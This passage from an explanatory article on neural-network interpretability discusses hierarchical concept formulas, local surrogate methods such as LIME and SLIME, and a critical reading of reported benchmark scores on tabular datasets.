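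Another approach is to write formulas over concepts that the network has already learned. "Dog" might be a weighted sum of "snout", "fur" and "floppy ears", each with its own formula in simpler features, and so on down to pixels. Lin and colleagues provide some support for this by showing that if a series of simple steps generates an image, a recogniser can undo the steps one at a time without losing any further information. They call their example, in which a computer draws cats and dogs, deliberately contrived and over-simplified.

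A hierarchy like this could make every step readable even if the whole remained long. If each concept depends on ten others and none are shared, four levels lead to 10,000 features at the bottom. Sharing would reduce that number, but experiments are needed to find out how much sharing occurs in a real network.

### Formulas that hold near one input

A researcher can also look for a formula that works only near a single case, rather than for all inputs. LIME, a widely used method, generates artificial inputs near the chosen case and fits a linear formula to the network's outputs. SLIME, which Fong and Motani introduced in 2025, uses symbolic regression instead. It also includes real data points near the chosen case, and gives artificial points less weight the further they are from it.

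Tan and colleagues compared SLIME with LIME on eight tabular datasets, using five randomly chosen cases from each. Six of the datasets involve classification, such as sorting loan applicants by credit risk. For these, the main score was the KL divergence between the formula's and the network's predicted probabilities at the chosen case, where 0 is a perfect match. SLIME scored 0.04 or less in 28 of the 30 cases, and LIME was better in only one.

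But that score covers a single point. For one loan applicant, SLIME's divergence was 0.00, yet its formula chose the same class as the network for only 5% of the surrounding points, with closer points given more weight. LIME did equally badly on those points. For one case from a table of incomes, SLIME fitted the network better than LIME at the case itself but had a much larger error over the neighbourhood (a cross-entropy of 15.94 against 1.17).

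The other two tables involve predicting a number: house prices in California and the strength of concrete. Their scores do cover the neighbourhood. SLIME had a higher R² than LIME in all ten cases, but its R² ranged from −0.74 to 0.81 and was negative in four of them. A negative R² means that the formula predicted worse than the neighbourhood's average would have.

LIME's R² was negative in nine of the ten cases and fell as low as −74. A linear formula fitted to the neighbourhood used for scoring should rarely do so badly, since simply predicting the average there would give an R² of zero. Tan and colleagues ran LIME with its default settings, which probably fit the formula over a much wider region. Ordinary linear regression on SLIME's sample would have been a fairer comparison, and would have shown how much the nonlinear formulas add.

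An expression that appears in several local formulas could still be a clue to a global one. Three of the five house-price formulas contain x₀/x₅, which is income divided by household size if the variables are in the dataset's usual order. The clue is weak because those three formulas had R² values of only −0.17, 0.21 and −0.07, but a researcher could test the ratio as a variable in a search over all the data.

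A good local formula is not by itself evidence that a global one exists, because the raw output of a ReLU network is exactly linear in a small enough region around almost any input, whatever the network has learned. The linear formula is short only when few inputs affect the output in that region. For a photograph with a million pixels, it could have a million coefficients.
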